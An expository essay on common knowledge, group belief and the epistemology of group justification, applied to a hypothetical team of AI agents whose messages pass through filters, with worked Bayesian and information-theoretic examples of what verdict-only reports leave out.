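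Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge about what the other general knows, and common knowledge has infinitely many levels. A short proof shows that no finite number of messages is enough for the generals to attack together. With no messages delivered, B knows nothing of the plan, so they can't attack together. Suppose that k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message didn't arrive. The last message therefore makes no difference, so k messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

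Halpern and Moses connect this to common knowledge in two steps. First, if a plan guarantees that the generals attack only together, then whenever they attack, both know that they are both attacking. Both also know that the plan works this way, so the attack is common knowledge. Second, where messages may fail to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have done so had no messages arrived. The sender of the last message to arrive can't tell whether it arrived. If p is common knowledge, the sender knows that it is, and would have known the same thing if the message had been lost. Because knowledge has to be true, p would have been common knowledge in that case too. Repeating the argument, removing one message each time, leads back to the case where none arrived.

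A team of agents faces the two generals' problem when a filter may drop a message without any notice. Suppose the network agent must move traffic off switch 7 at the same moment as the software agent moves payments to a backup database, because the shop will lose orders if either acts alone. If their messages go through a router that sometimes misdirects messages, no exchange of confirmations can guarantee that the agents act together, since the confirmations can be misdirected too.

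Filtering alone doesn't have this effect. If a filter drops only messages longer than 500 words, and it is common knowledge that shorter ones always arrive, the agents can coordinate by keeping their messages short. The theorem also doesn't apply to what agents know from the start. If the developer gives all four agents the same ticket and the same instructions, which say that they all have it, the ticket can be common knowledge. Only the hardware agent observed the overheating, and the others can learn of it only through messages, so it can't be common knowledge.

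Even guaranteed delivery doesn't always produce common knowledge. Halpern and Moses imagine two processors, R2 and D2, linked by a channel that delivers every message either at once or after ε seconds. R2 sends a message and has to wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 doesn't know when R2 sent it, so each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, and the two never reach common knowledge. They could reach it if they shared a clock and R2 put the sending time in the message. Since real systems always have some uncertainty about timing, Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, neither practical systems nor people can attain common knowledge.

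### What is enough for acting together

Computers and people do coordinate, because few joint actions have to happen at the same instant. Halpern and Moses define weaker states of knowledge for less strict kinds of coordination.

| State of knowledge | What it requires of messages | What the agents can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | Certain delivery with no uncertainty about timing, or a time limit and a shared clock | They act at the same instant |
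| ε-common knowledge | Each message reaches all agents within ε seconds of one another | They act within ε seconds of one another |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each message arrives sooner or later | If one acts, the others eventually will |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each message arrives before a stated time T | Each acts when its own clock shows T |

Timestamped common knowledge suits work done in phases, because T can be "the start of phase 2" even if the agents start that phase at different times. None of these states helps the generals. Halpern and Moses prove that when messages may be lost, no plan can guarantee that if one general attacks, the other will ever follow.

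The generals can still achieve a high probability of acting together if they know how often messages get lost. Suppose a filter loses one message in ten, each independently of the others. The network agent sends its plan three times and then acts, and the software agent acts if it receives any copy. The network agent then acts alone only one time in a thousand. But real filters may not lose messages independently. If a router sends a temperature warning to the wrong queue because of how the warning is worded, it will probably do the same with the second and third copies, so the risk could stay close to one in ten. Rewording the message or sending it by another route would help more than repeating it.

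Agents can also act as if they had common knowledge when they don't. Halpern and Moses consider this reasonable when no agent will ever receive information that contradicts the assumption. But they warn of a "window of vulnerability", such as the period when some sites of a database have recorded a transaction and others haven't. If the software agent acts during such a window, it may rely on a colleague who doesn't yet have the plan.

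### When the update never arrives

Pooling beliefs is harder than pooling knowledge, because beliefs can contradict each other. If the hardware agent believes that switch 7 is hot and the software agent believes that it is cool, no possibility is compatible with both. In *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024) deal with such conflicts in their Group Justified Perspective model, which they built for planning software. In this model, a belief is justified if the agent has seen evidence that it was true and no sign that this has changed.

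In the model, an agent believes that a quantity still has the value the agent last saw. The agent gives up this belief only when it doesn't see that value now but would if the belief were still correct. For instance, an agent that remembers a cup on a table stops believing the cup is there when it looks at the table and sees no cup.

In the main example, a box contains the number 2. Agent a looks inside and steps back. A hidden agent then subtracts 1, and agent b looks inside and sees a 1. Each agent sees the other look, but not what the other sees. So a believes that the number is 2 and that b believes this too, while b believes that it is 1 and that a believes this too. Both are wrong about what the other believes, but each believes that the number is below 3, believes that the other believes it, and so on without end. They therefore have a common belief that the number is below 3, although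 they never had common knowledge of this.

Agents can also be wrong about which beliefs they share. Hu and colleagues gave their planner the goal of making agent a believe that the two agents had a common belief in 2, while agent b believed that they had a common belief in 1. The planner found a four-step plan. Two language-model agents could reach the same state if one read a shared file before an edit and the other read it afterward. Each would treat its own version as agreed and see no reason to mention it.

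We can test the model's standard of justification on the outage team. Suppose the software agent read at 13:40 that switch 7 was at 55 °C. By 13:50 the switch is hot, but the router sends the warning to the maintenance queue. At 14:10, the software agent still believes the switch is cool. Under the model, this belief is justified, as a's belief in the number 2 is, because the agent has seen evidence for it and no sign of change.

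A justified belief can be false, and this standard becomes easier to meet as the filter removes more messages. An agent that never received another update about the switch could remain fully justified in its belief for years. The standard does not depend on how old the evidence is, how often switches overheat, or whether anyone would have told the agent about a change. This matters less in the planning problems for which Hu and colleagues designed the model, because the planner knows every action that can change a value. For agents behind a filter, a better standard would also require that, if the value had changed, the agent would probably have seen a sign of it.

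The model works better for the team as a whole. Its version of distributed belief uses the most recent observation by any member. The hardware agent read the temperature at 13:50, ten minutes after the software agent, so the team's distributed belief is that the switch is hot. A developer with logs of what each agent read and when could calculate the distributed belief and flag any agent whose own belief differs. But the model assumes observations are accurate, so the latest one would override a better one from a minute earlier even if it came from a broken sensor or a bad summary.

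### When a new member removes knowledge

In the standard logic of distributed knowledge, adding a member to a group never reduces what the group knows, because the new member's information can only rule out more possibilities. This no longer holds if some of the evidence may be misleading. In the thesis *Virtual Group Knowledge on Topological Evidence Models*, dos Santos Gomes (2025) develops a logic for such cases. A justification is a piece of evidence that is consistent with all the other evidence. An agent believes a claim if it has a justification for it, and knows the claim if it has a justification that is also correct. Group knowledge is assessed in the same way, using all the members' evidence.

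Suppose the network log correctly records that switch 7 began losing traffic at 13:57, three minutes before the release. The network agent has no evidence to the contrary, so it knows that the trouble came first. A fifth agent then joins the team with a maintenance note that the network clock is eight minutes slow, which would put the start of the trouble at 14:05. The note is out of date because somebody has since corrected the clock. Still, the log and the note conflict, so neither can serve as a justification. The larger team therefore doesn't know that the trouble came first, although the network agent on its own does.

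Earlier researchers saw this as a defect and changed the definition of individual or distributed knowledge to prevent it. The thesis defends it, arguing that a group's knowledge should reflect what its members could achieve by communicating. If the network agent and the new agent compared their evidence, they would no longer be entitled to say when the trouble began, at least until they checked the clock.

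In this logic, the note counts against the team's knowledge as soon as the fifth agent has it, even if a filter stops it from reaching anyone else. The Group Justified Perspective model evaluates each agent's belief using only what that agent has seen. A developer could keep the network agent confident by withholding the note, and the agent would be right in this case because the note is wrong. But it would be just as confident if the note were correct, because it can't tell the two cases apart. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence that nobody passed on should count against a group's belief.

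### Sharing only what bears on a topic

The logics so far consider what a team would know if its members shared everything. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada (2023), in *(Arbitrary) Partial Communication*, study members who share only what they know about a topic, perhaps because the channel is limited or because they are competing. The topic is a claim, χ, that may be true or false. When the members of a group S tell everybody what they know about χ, the uncertainty of any agent i changes from Rᵢ to

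Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ ∩ (Rₛ ∪ A)

Here Rᵢ is the set of pairs of possibilities that agent i can't tell apart, Rₛ is the set of pairs that no member of S can tell apart, and A is the set of pairs that agree about χ. So agent i learns to tell two possibilities apart only if they differ about χ and some member of S could already tell them apart.

This is enough to reproduce the hardware agent's report. Suppose the topic is whether any device is down. The hardware agent knows that none is, and that switch 7 is hot. After it shares what it knows about the topic, the writer can rule out every possibility in which a device is down. But all devices could be running whether switch 7 is hot or cool, so the writer learns nothing about its temperature. The hardware agent answered the question fully and truthfully, but the choice of question filtered out the fact that the switch is hot.

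Suppose the topic is instead whether switch 7 is to blame, and that only a hot switch could be. If the switch is to blame, the writer learns that it is hot. If the switch is hot but not to blame, the writer can't rule out that it is cool, because a cool switch wouldn't be to blame either. But the hardware agent has the same information in both cases, so it couldn't know which of the two messages to send. The formula describes the effect of an idealised conversation, and for some topics no agent could follow it as a rule for writing reports.

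Widening the topic doesn't fully remove the problem. Galimullin and Velázquez-Quesada point out in *Topic-Based Communication Between Agents* that no single topic has, in every situation, the same effect as sharing everything. They also show that checking a topic is easier than choosing one. Given a full list of possibilities, a program can work out what a particular conversation would teach each agent in polynomial time, which means the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. Deciding whether any topic would produce a desired result is PSPACE-complete, and computer scientists generally expect such problems to take far longer in the worst case.

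## When a group's belief is justified

Only the hardware agent in the outage team knew that switch 7 was hot. That fact may or may not count against the team's verdict, depending on how a group's justification relates to what its members know. Philosophers have given several incompatible accounts of this relation. Silva tests his own account on three short cases about a painting, adapted from cases by Jennifer Lackey. The cases suit agent teams well because in two of them the members tell each other only their conclusion.

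Three detectives want to know whether somebody stole the painting. If anyone did, it was one of three suspects, A, B or C, acting alone.

In the *different bases* case, each detective has separate evidence proving that A committed a theft. They don't describe this evidence to one another, perhaps because they can exchange only brief messages, or because understanding it takes expertise that the others lack. They report only that they have strong evidence of a theft, and the team concludes that there was one. Silva thinks this belief is justified, and most philosophers who write on the subject agree that members may have different grounds.

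In the *conflicting bases* case, the detectives send the same reports, but one has strong evidence against A alone, another against B alone and another against C alone. Each has good grounds for believing that a theft occurred but doesn't know that the others' evidence contradicts those grounds. Silva agrees with Lackey that the team isn't justified. On their view, one member's evidence can defeat the group's justification even if the other members never learn of it.

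In the *neglected inquiry* case, the detectives spend ten minutes on the job and all find strong evidence of a theft. Another five minutes would have shown them that the curator had moved the painting for an exhibition. Everything they know points to a theft, but they also know that they could easily find out more. Silva denies that the team is justified, because its members lacked evidence they should have had.

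The team with different bases and the team with conflicting bases both report only verdicts. Their messages are identical, so anyone who reads only the messages can't tell which team's belief is justified.

### The detectives' evidence in numbers

Silva argues that the conflicting evidence doesn't support the guilt of any one suspect and therefore doesn't support a theft. An invented numerical version of the case shows when this is right. Before the investigation, the probability of no theft is 1/2, and each suspect has a 1/6 probability of being the thief. Each detective's evidence has a 0.9 probability of turning up if the suspect it points to is guilty, 0.001 if another suspect is guilty, and 0.02 if nobody stole anything. The three pieces of evidence are independent given what really happened.

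By Bayes' rule, a detective who has only one piece of evidence should give a theft the probability

(1/6)(0.9 + 0.001 + 0.001) / [(1/6)(0.9 + 0.001 + 0.001) + (1/2)(0.02)] ≈ 0.94

To pool the evidence, we multiply the chances of all three pieces under each possibility and weight the result by the prior probability:

Theft: 3 × (1/6) × 0.9 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.00000045

No theft: (1/2) × 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.000004

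The pooled probability of a theft is therefore only about 0.10. If A is guilty, the evidence against A is no surprise, but the evidence against B and the evidence against C are each a one-in-a-thousand accident. If there was no theft, all three pieces of evidence are one-in-fifty accidents, which together are more likely than two one-in-a-thousand accidents.

The pieces of evidence are independent given who the thief was, but not given only that there was a theft. The verdicts omit the thief's identity, so a reader who sees only the verdicts might mistakenly multiply their odds. A probability of 0.94 corresponds to odds of about 15 to 1, so multiplying three such verdicts gives about 3,400 to 1, or a probability above 0.999.

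Small changes to the numbers can reverse the result.

| The detectives' evidence | Theft, according to each detective | Theft, on the pooled evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting, as above | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Conflicting, with a 0.001 chance of each piece if there was no theft | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Conflicting, with a 0.05 chance of each piece if another suspect is guilty | 0.94 | 0.996 |
| All three pieces against A | 0.94 | Above 0.9999 |

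So conflicting grounds don't always defeat the conclusion. When the chance of no theft drops from 0.02 to 0.001, each suspect has a probability of about one third, yet a theft is nearly certain. Silva's step from "no particular thief" to "no theft" fails in that version. And since a verdict of 0.94 appears in three of the four rows, a reader can't tell even from exact probabilities whether the team's evidence makes a theft almost certain or unlikely.

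### Counting justified members

On the simplest account, a group justifiedly believes a claim if enough of its members do. Lackey argues against this in *When Do Groups Know*, an article in The Philosophers' Magazine, using the example of a prison with 99 guards. All the guards know that only Alan, Bart or Chris could be planning an escape. A third of them justifiedly believe that only Alan is planning one, a third that only Bart is, and a third that only Chris is. All 99 therefore justifiedly believe that somebody is planning an escape. But for each of the three men, 66 guards justifiedly believe that he isn't planning one. If a majority is enough, the group is justified in ruling out all three, so it justifiedly believes both that somebody is planning an escape and that nobody is.

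The same contradiction arises for the detectives with conflicting bases because, for each suspect, two of the three have evidence of innocence. Even if a group needn't believe everything that follows from its beliefs, as a defender of counting could say, this group would have to act on "somebody did it" while treating every suspect as innocent.

Alvin Goldman's social process reliabilism adds a condition on how the group combines its members' beliefs. Bernhard (2015) sets out the theory's two principles in *Can We Know?*. First, other things being equal, a group's belief is more justified the more members justifiedly believe the claim and the fewer justifiedly reject it. Second, a belief formed by combining members' beliefs is justified only to the extent that the method of combining them is conditionally reliable. Deduction, for example, is conditionally reliable because it can be trusted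 to give true conclusions only if its premises are true.

Goldman counts the members who hold a belief separately from those who are justified in holding it. In Bernhard's example, two biologists and a cult member all reject creationism, the cult member because she thinks aliens brought humans to Earth. All three hold the belief, but only the two biologists are justified. A team whose agents report only their verdicts can count how many agents hold a belief, but not how many are justified in holding it.

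Goldman treats combining members' beliefs as a kind of reasoning by the group. He adopts Sanford Goldberg's idea that a belief-forming process can begin in one person and end in another, much as memory links a present belief to how it was first formed. Bernhard objects that Goldman assumes the group works with its members' beliefs, when in practice it works with what they say, which may not be truthful. Filters add to this problem, since a summary can change even an honest agent's statement before it reaches other agents. A reliabilist can deal with the problem by testing the whole process, including the filters.

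Such a test wouldn't necessarily detect conflicting bases. Suppose the detectives' evidence points to the same suspect in 98 investigations out of 100. A team that announces a theft whenever all three detectives report one could have an excellent record, and the reliabilist would have to call its belief justified in the other two cases too, unless the process is defined more narrowly. Goldman's "other things being equal" leaves room for an exception when bases conflict, but the two principles don't include one.

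### Reasons that a group accepts

Other philosophers start from the reasons a group adopts as its own. Schwengerer's *An Anchored Joint Acceptance Account of Group Justification* discusses two versions. For Frederick Schmitt, a group's belief is justified if the group holds it for a good reason, and a reason belongs to the group only if all the members would openly express willingness to accept it jointly. For Raul Hakli, the group must be able to defend the claim against reasonable challenges, using reasons it can collectively accept and standards its wider community shares.

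The usual argument for such views concerns a jury. Each juror has heard from a reliable source that witnesses saw the defendant running from the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has excluded this as hearsay. On the remaining evidence, the jury believes he is innocent. The jury seems justified in this belief, even though no individual juror would be.

Lackey replies that a group could make itself justified in believing almost anything by refusing to accept inconvenient facts. In a version of her tobacco-company case, everyone at Philip Morris knows that smoking is dangerous and thinks this gives the company a reason to print warnings, but none of them will accept it as the company's reason because of the financial risk. The company might still accept a few small but properly conducted studies in which no smoker fell ill, and under the joint acceptance account it could then justifiedly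 believe that smoking is safe. Schwengerer also quotes a variant in which the members jointly accept that all the scientists are liars.

A developer who writes a filter has the same power as those directors. If the filter keeps the temperature readings out of what the outage team accepts, then on Schmitt's account the team has no reason to doubt that the release is to blame, and removing that evidence would have made its verdict justified.

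Lackey holds that the jury in the jury case is legally but not epistemically justified. Simion (2022) disagrees in *Review of 'The Epistemology of Groups'*, arguing that a jury exists to evaluate evidence and that the hearsay rule is one of the norms that make a collection of people a jury. Simion concludes that the jury is justified, but that the same twelve people, considered simply as "the jurors", aren't.

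If Simion is right, some filters may define what counts as a team's evidence, as courtroom rules do. A rule that excludes a sensor with a record of false alarms could plausibly do this because it serves accuracy. Cutting a log at 500 lines to save money lacks that justification. Even a rule that serves accuracy can sometimes exclude good evidence, such as the reliable hearsay in Lackey's case. The dispute is about whether the group may rely on the rule when that happens.

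Schwengerer tries to keep joint acceptance while preventing manipulation. On his "anchored" account, the reasons that a group accepts give it a provisional degree of justification, d′, provided that its way of forming beliefs is reliable overall. The evidence that the group should have had sets a ceiling, d*. Its final degree of justification is

d = min(d′, d*)

Suppose the outage team accepts evidence that supports blaming the release to degree 0.8, but the evidence it should have had supports this only to degree 0.2. The team's belief is then justified only to degree 0.2. Evidence that a team should have had but didn't accept can lower its degree of justification but never raise it.

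Evidence limits how justified a group's belief can be if it is relevant to the group's role and easily available to the group. Schwengerer takes this to mean that enough operative members have the evidence, or should have it, and that their evidence fits together when combined. He gives members more weight in their own fields. If a finance officer has a weight of 0.75 on financial questions and one informed colleague has 0.05, their information has a total weight of 0.80, even though four other executives know nothing about it. The hardware agent's reading could count in the same way, because the agent is responsible for temperatures.

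He adds that colleagues are an easy source of information, so a group can't reduce the evidence available to it by restricting discussion. This is harder to apply to software. If the hardware agent has already stopped and the writer has no tool for restarting it, the writer can't easily consult it, although the developer could easily have provided the tool or kept the agent running.

Schwengerer accepts the awkward consequence that, on his account, Philip Morris has no reason to print warnings, although it should have one and is to blame for lacking it. He also concedes that supporters of joint acceptance may find the result uncomfortably close to Lackey's view.

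### Lackey's account, clause by clause

Lackey calls her view the Group Epistemic Agent Account. A group justifiedly believes a claim if and only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. (a) A significant percentage of its operative members justifiedly believe the claim, and (b) the grounds of their beliefs form a coherent set when added together.
2. If the members fully disclosed their relevant evidence and deliberated about it rationally, in line with their duties as individuals and as members, no further evidence would emerge that left the claim insufficiently probable.

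Clause 1(a) prevents directors from removing evidence by vote, since people can't simply choose what evidence they have. Clause 1(b) addresses the case of the prison guards. Clause 2 also covers evidence held by non-operative members and, because it mentions duties, evidence that members should have gathered.

Clause 2 matters most for the outage team. If the writer is the only operative member, the team may well pass 1(a), because the reports the writer received favour the release, and it passes 1(b), because there is only one set of grounds. But it fails clause 2, because full disclosure would reveal the hot switch and the traffic loss at 13:57, which make the release a much less probable cause. The team's belief is therefore unjustified, even if the writer's own belief is justified.

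Clause 1(b) can make a nearly certain belief count as unjustified. The detectives' pooled evidence gives a theft a probability of 0.999, but they disagree about the thief. If their grounds are "A did it" and "B did it", those grounds are incoherent and the belief fails the clause. Lackey treats the guards' grounds this way, because the guards deduce that there is an escape plan from their belief about who is planning it. If the grounds are instead the underlying clues, such as a footprint and a fingerprint, they may all be genuine and consistent, and then only clause 2 determines whether the belief is justified. The clues seem the better choice for agent teams, because an agent's intermediate conclusion may be wrong even when its records are sound.

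Clause 2 faces an objection from Lackey's own work on testimony. She describes a teacher who believes in creationism but teaches evolution accurately. The pupils can be justified in believing what she teaches. If a group learns from its members as pupils learn from a teacher, it may be justified whenever their reports are reliable and the group itself has no evidence against the claim, regardless of what the members' combined evidence supports. The analogy is weakest when messages are filtered. The teacher's lessons are reliable about evolution, but the hardware agent's true statement that all devices were running was a poor guide to whether any of them was overheating.

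Simion objects to the role of operative members in Lackey's account. Suppose nearly everyone in a country believes in witches without evidence, while the king and his three ministers know there are none. If the king and ministers are the operative members, Lackey's account implies that the people of this country justifiedly believe there are no witches. Lackey could use Simion's own distinction between the jury and the jurors to reply that the state and its population are two groups with different operative members.

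Nagel's uninformed directors also expose a loophole in the full-disclosure clause, especially if the company gives them starting assumptions that make them doubt the truth. In the 1950s, the tobacco industry funded many small health studies and publicised the few that happened to find no harm. Directors who had seen only those studies might be individually justified, and a long discussion among them might not change their minds. A developer could do the same to a team by telling every agent that heat warnings are usually false alarms. The hardware agent could then disclose the temperature to everyone without changing the verdict.

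One way to close the loophole is to ask what the disclosed evidence supports, regardless of what the members would conclude from it. That doesn't help if the group has made sure that no member holds the evidence. Nagel cites Richard Pettigrew, who compares such arrangements to wilful blindness in law. Pettigrew holds that a company is liable for setting up procedures that can't give it the beliefs it needs to keep its customers safe.

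### Silva's alternative and the tea-leaf jury

Silva's account, Evidentialist Responsibilism for Groups, replaces the imagined discussion with the evidence that members actually have. A group justifiedly believes a claim on the basis of evidence E if and only if:

1. E is a sufficient reason to believe the claim, and enough of the operative members' total evidence contains nothing that would make it insufficient.
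2. The group is epistemically responsible in believing the claim on the basis of E.

A group is responsible if enough operative members fulfil the duties of their roles and the group properly bases its belief on E. The detectives fail the first condition because they neglected their duty to investigate. Members don't have to believe the claim themselves, so Silva can say that the board is still justified in believing its conclusion even though all its directors have come to doubt it.

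His other argument against clause 1(a) builds on a case by John Turri. A juror knows that the accused man had a motive and had threatened the victim, that several witnesses put him at the scene, and that his fingerprints were all over the weapon. She concludes that he is guilty, but her only reason for thinking these facts point to guilt is a tea-leaf reading. Her evidence is excellent, but her belief isn't justified because she uses that evidence so badly.

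Silva imagines a jury of people like this. They know that tea leaves aren't acceptable evidence in court, so they don't mention them and argue as a sensible jury would, from the motive, the threats, the witnesses and the fingerprints. According to Silva, the jury is justified in believing the man guilty even though none of its members is. Lackey's account implies that the jury isn't justified, because it requires justified members.

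A defender of Lackey might say that the jurors would pick up the good reasoning during their discussion and become justified too. Silva answers that people can recognise an argument as sound without basing their belief on it. That answer creates a problem for his own case, because if the jurors would have voted guilty whatever anyone said in the jury room, the discussion didn't produce the verdict, and the jury seems no better justified than its members. Silva needs a jury that would have acquitted if the arguments in the discussion had gone the other way.

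A developer could build an agent team like that by requiring it to derive its verdict from a list of checked facts by a fixed procedure. The agents might individually favour hardware faults only because their instructions list hardware first, but the verdict wouldn't depend on that preference. Such a team could be justified even if none of its agents were, so clause 1(a) looks too strict for it.

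Silva also objects to the words "would not" in Lackey's clause 2. On the standard reading of such conditionals, the clause holds only if no damaging evidence emerges in any of the nearby possible situations in which the members disclose everything and deliberate. Suppose that in three of a hundred such discussions, someone would think of an ingenious argument against the group's belief. The group would then lack justification now because of an argument it would almost certainly never have found. An individual, by contrast, can be justified in accepting a reliable expert's view even if long reflection would later show that the expert was mistaken. The clause also doesn't specify whether the deliberation should last an hour or several years.

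Lackey's supporters could change "would not" to "would probably not" and limit the discussion to what members already know or should have found out. The clause would still serve its main purpose, because the outage team's members don't need an ingenious argument to see why a hot switch matters once the hardware agent mentions it.

Silva's first clause has its own weakness when messages are filtered, because it covers only evidence held by *enough* of the *operative* members. He deliberately leaves "enough" vague and says that one member's evidence may sometimes suffice. But if the writer is the outage team's only operative member, the hot switch isn't part of the relevant evidence. The verdict could then be unjustified only because of the duties in the second clause, such as a duty to ask for temperatures if the writer's role included one. A developer could weaken this requirement too, by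 giving the writer a narrower role.

### Which reason the group relies on

Silva allows a group's belief to rest on all its members' grounds together, even if no member relies on all of them. Brown (2022), in *Group Belief for a Reason*, doubts that such groups work this way. In her example, 60 of 100 scientists believe a result, 20 for each of three compatible reasons. If the group's belief rested on all three reasons together, it should survive the loss of two. But when new evidence defeats two of them, the 40 scientists who relied on those reasons change their minds, leaving 20 believers. On a majority view of group belief, the group then drops the result, even though the third reason is undefeated.

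She also doubts that a group has every piece of evidence that some member has, particularly evidence that the member keeps private or that is irrelevant to the group's interests. On her view, a group believes something for a reason if that reason causes the group's belief in the right way, and its members may believe the same thing for a different reason. For example, a company's managers might all believe, because of test results, that the company isn't polluting a river, while the company believes it because admitting pollution would be expensive. If the tests had shown pollution, the managers would have changed their minds but the company wouldn't have.

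Silva can reply that such counterfactuals are only fallible signs of what a belief is based on, as Brown accepts. Unlike her scientists, the detectives have also told each other that they have strong evidence. A detective whose own evidence failed could keep believing in the theft on a colleague's word, so the group might keep its belief.

The causal view does explain what is wrong with the conflicting bases. The clues lead the detectives to report a theft, and the reports lead the team to believe there was one. If the clues had agreed about the thief, the reports would have been the same, so the team's belief doesn't depend on whether its grounds are consistent. Verdict-only reports also make corrections difficult. If the outage team learns that a test script produced the timeouts, the writer can't work out how far to lower the software agent's 80 per cent, because the agent's report didn't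 include how much of that figure rested on the timeouts.

Brown's account also allows a group to include software. She describes a company that may start production only if a complex safety condition holds. Different employees enter different parts of the information, and an automatic system combines them and sends a worker the instruction to start. Brown thinks the company can know that the condition holds even though no employee does, and the worker only needs to know that the instruction came. Similarly, a team of agents could know something that no single agent knows, as long as the system that combines their reports receives all the parts.

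### Verdicts on the three cases

The accounts agree about the case of different bases and disagree about the other two. The table uses the original version of the conflicting evidence case, in which the pooled probability of a theft is 0.10.

| Account | Different bases | Conflicting bases | Neglected inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting justified members | Justified | Justified, and equally justified in believing that there was no theft | Justified only if the individual detectives are |
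| Goldman | Justified if the way of combining beliefs is reliable | Same as for different bases, unless conflict counts as an exception | Depends on how often ten-minute inquiries get it right |
| Schmitt | Justified if the team would accept the reports as its reason | Same as for different bases | Justified on the same condition |
| Hakli | Justified if the team can defend its belief | Doubtful once somebody asks who did it | Doubtful once somebody asks about the curator |
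| Schwengerer | Justified if the team accepts the reports | Not justified | Not justified |
| Lackey | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |
| Silva | Justified | Not justified | Not justified |

Schwengerer, Lackey and Silva give the same answers here, but their answers would differ if the chance of no theft were 0.001 and the pooled probability 0.999. On Silva's account, the team would then be justified, because its total evidence is a sufficient reason to believe in a theft. Lackey's coherence clause would still count against the team if its belief is based on the detectives' conclusions. Schwengerer's account has a similar problem, because evidence that doesn't fit together isn't easily available in his sense, and without that evidence nothing supports a theft. Silva's answer is better, because the detectives' conclusions conflict only about who the thief is.

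### What the accounts require of a filter

Each account sets a different standard for what a team of agents may leave out of its messages.

| Account | What a filtered team must do | What a filter could still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Counting justified members | Find out how many agents justifiedly believe the verdict | Any conflict among their grounds |
| Goldman | Show that the whole process, including the filter, is reliable | The decisive fact in an unusual case |
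| Joint acceptance | Pass on the reasons that the team adopts as its own | Anything the team or its developer prefers not to adopt |
| Schwengerer | Match the evidence that is relevant to its role and easily available | Evidence that contradicts what other agents have |
| Lackey | Leave out nothing that would probably overturn the verdict if the agents shared everything | Facts that no agent holds or had a duty to find |
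| Silva | Leave out nothing held by enough operative agents that would overturn the verdict, and have the agents do their jobs | Facts held only by agents that don't count as operative |

Lackey's full-disclosure clause, in its "probably" version, and Silva's total-evidence clause require nearly the same thing if every agent that gathers evidence counts as operative. Counting them all is a sensible way to apply Silva's account to software. Human organisations usually have some independent basis for saying who settles what the group believes, but a developer can make the writer the only operative agent by changing a line of configuration, and that change shouldn't stop the hot switch from counting.

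Neither demand rules out filtering. The hardware agent may leave out thousands of normal readings, as long as they wouldn't change the verdict even when combined with the other agents' information. But it often can't tell this on its own, because the importance of a hot switch depends partly on the network agent's traffic figures and the software agent's list of timeouts.

Lackey's clause concerns what *would* happen if the members disclosed everything, so a team can satisfy it without disclosing anything. The detectives with different bases satisfy it this way. Their belief is justified, but none of them is in a position to know that it is justified, because their messages would have been the same if their evidence had conflicted.

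## Whether a report carries enough evidence

The detectives' reports of 0.94 were compatible with both a near-certain theft and an unlikely one, so even a careful reader could not have told which it was. Chu and Shen measure how much such a report leaves out and distinguish this from the agents' mistakes. They set three requirements for a team's messages.

| Requirement | What it demands | How the outage team could fail it |
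|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The message format preserves all the information the joint decision needs | "New release, 80 per cent" has no room for evidence about the switch |
| Selection | The sender identifies the relevant evidence and sends it | The hardware agent could send temperatures, but writes that all devices are running |
| Utilization | The receiver uses the evidence correctly | The writer receives the temperature of switch 7 and misreads it |

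Each failure can lead to the same wrong verdict, but the remedies differ. A more capable writer would misread fewer temperatures but still couldn't report one that the format had no room for.

### What a probability leaves out

Chu and Shen's simplest example concerns an order for a part that comes with one of two connector types. One agent knows which type the customer ordered, another knows which type arrived, and the team has to decide whether they match. Both types are equally likely, and the type that arrived doesn't depend on the type ordered. So whichever type each agent sees, it should put the probability of a match at 50 per cent. Both agents correctly report 50 per cent, but the team still can't tell whether the types match. If the agents had sent the connector types instead, the team would have known for certain.

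To measure this kind of loss in general, let Y be the answer to a yes-or-no question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. S is the information all the agents share, Uᵢ is agent i's private evidence, and U is everybody's private evidence together. An agent that reasons perfectly reports

Pᵢ* = Pr(Y = 1 | S, Uᵢ)

which is the probability of yes given the shared information and the agent's own evidence. P* is the full list of these reports.

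Chu and Shen score a prediction by its log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer. A prediction of 0.9 loses 0.105 if the answer is yes and 2.303 if it is no. The lowest average loss that anyone can achieve with S and some further information Z is the conditional entropy H(Y | S, Z), the uncertainty about Y that remains once S and Z are known. The reporting loss is the difference between what a reader can achieve with the reports and with the evidence itself:

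Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U)

The reports follow from S and U, so a reader who already has S and U learns nothing more from P*. We can therefore add P* to the second term without changing its value:

Δ = H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U, P*) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The last expression, a conditional mutual information, measures how much the private evidence would still reduce uncertainty about Y for a reader who has the shared information and all the reports. If it is zero, the reports are sufficient.

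In the connector example, the reports leave the reader with even odds, so H(Y | S, P*) is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). The connector types leave no uncertainty, so H(Y | S, U) is zero. The reporting loss is therefore 0.693 nats, the maximum for a yes-or-no question. Since the definition assumes perfect reasoning, better models would also report 50 per cent and wouldn't reduce the loss.

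### Counting shared evidence once

Probabilities alone can also be enough for a reader. Suppose the agents' shared evidence gives a 0.8 probability that switch 7 is faulty. Two agents each check a different sensor that is right 70 per cent of the time, and both sensors indicate a fault.

1. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1.
2. A sensor indicates a fault with probability 0.7 if there is one and 0.3 if there isn't, so its reading multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33.
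3. Each agent arrives at odds of 9.33 to 1 and reports about 0.90.
4. A reader who multiplies the two agents' odds, which is the same as adding their log-odds, gets 87.1 to 1, or 0.989.
5. But both reports already include the shared odds of 4 to 1. Dividing by 4 once leaves 21.8 to 1, or 0.956.

Double counting therefore puts the chance that the switch is fine at about 1 per cent, when it should be over 4 per cent. With n agents, the shared evidence appears n times and the reader has to remove it n − 1 times:

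logit Pr(Y = 1 | S, U) = Σ logit Pᵢ* − (n − 1) · logit Pr(Y = 1 | S)

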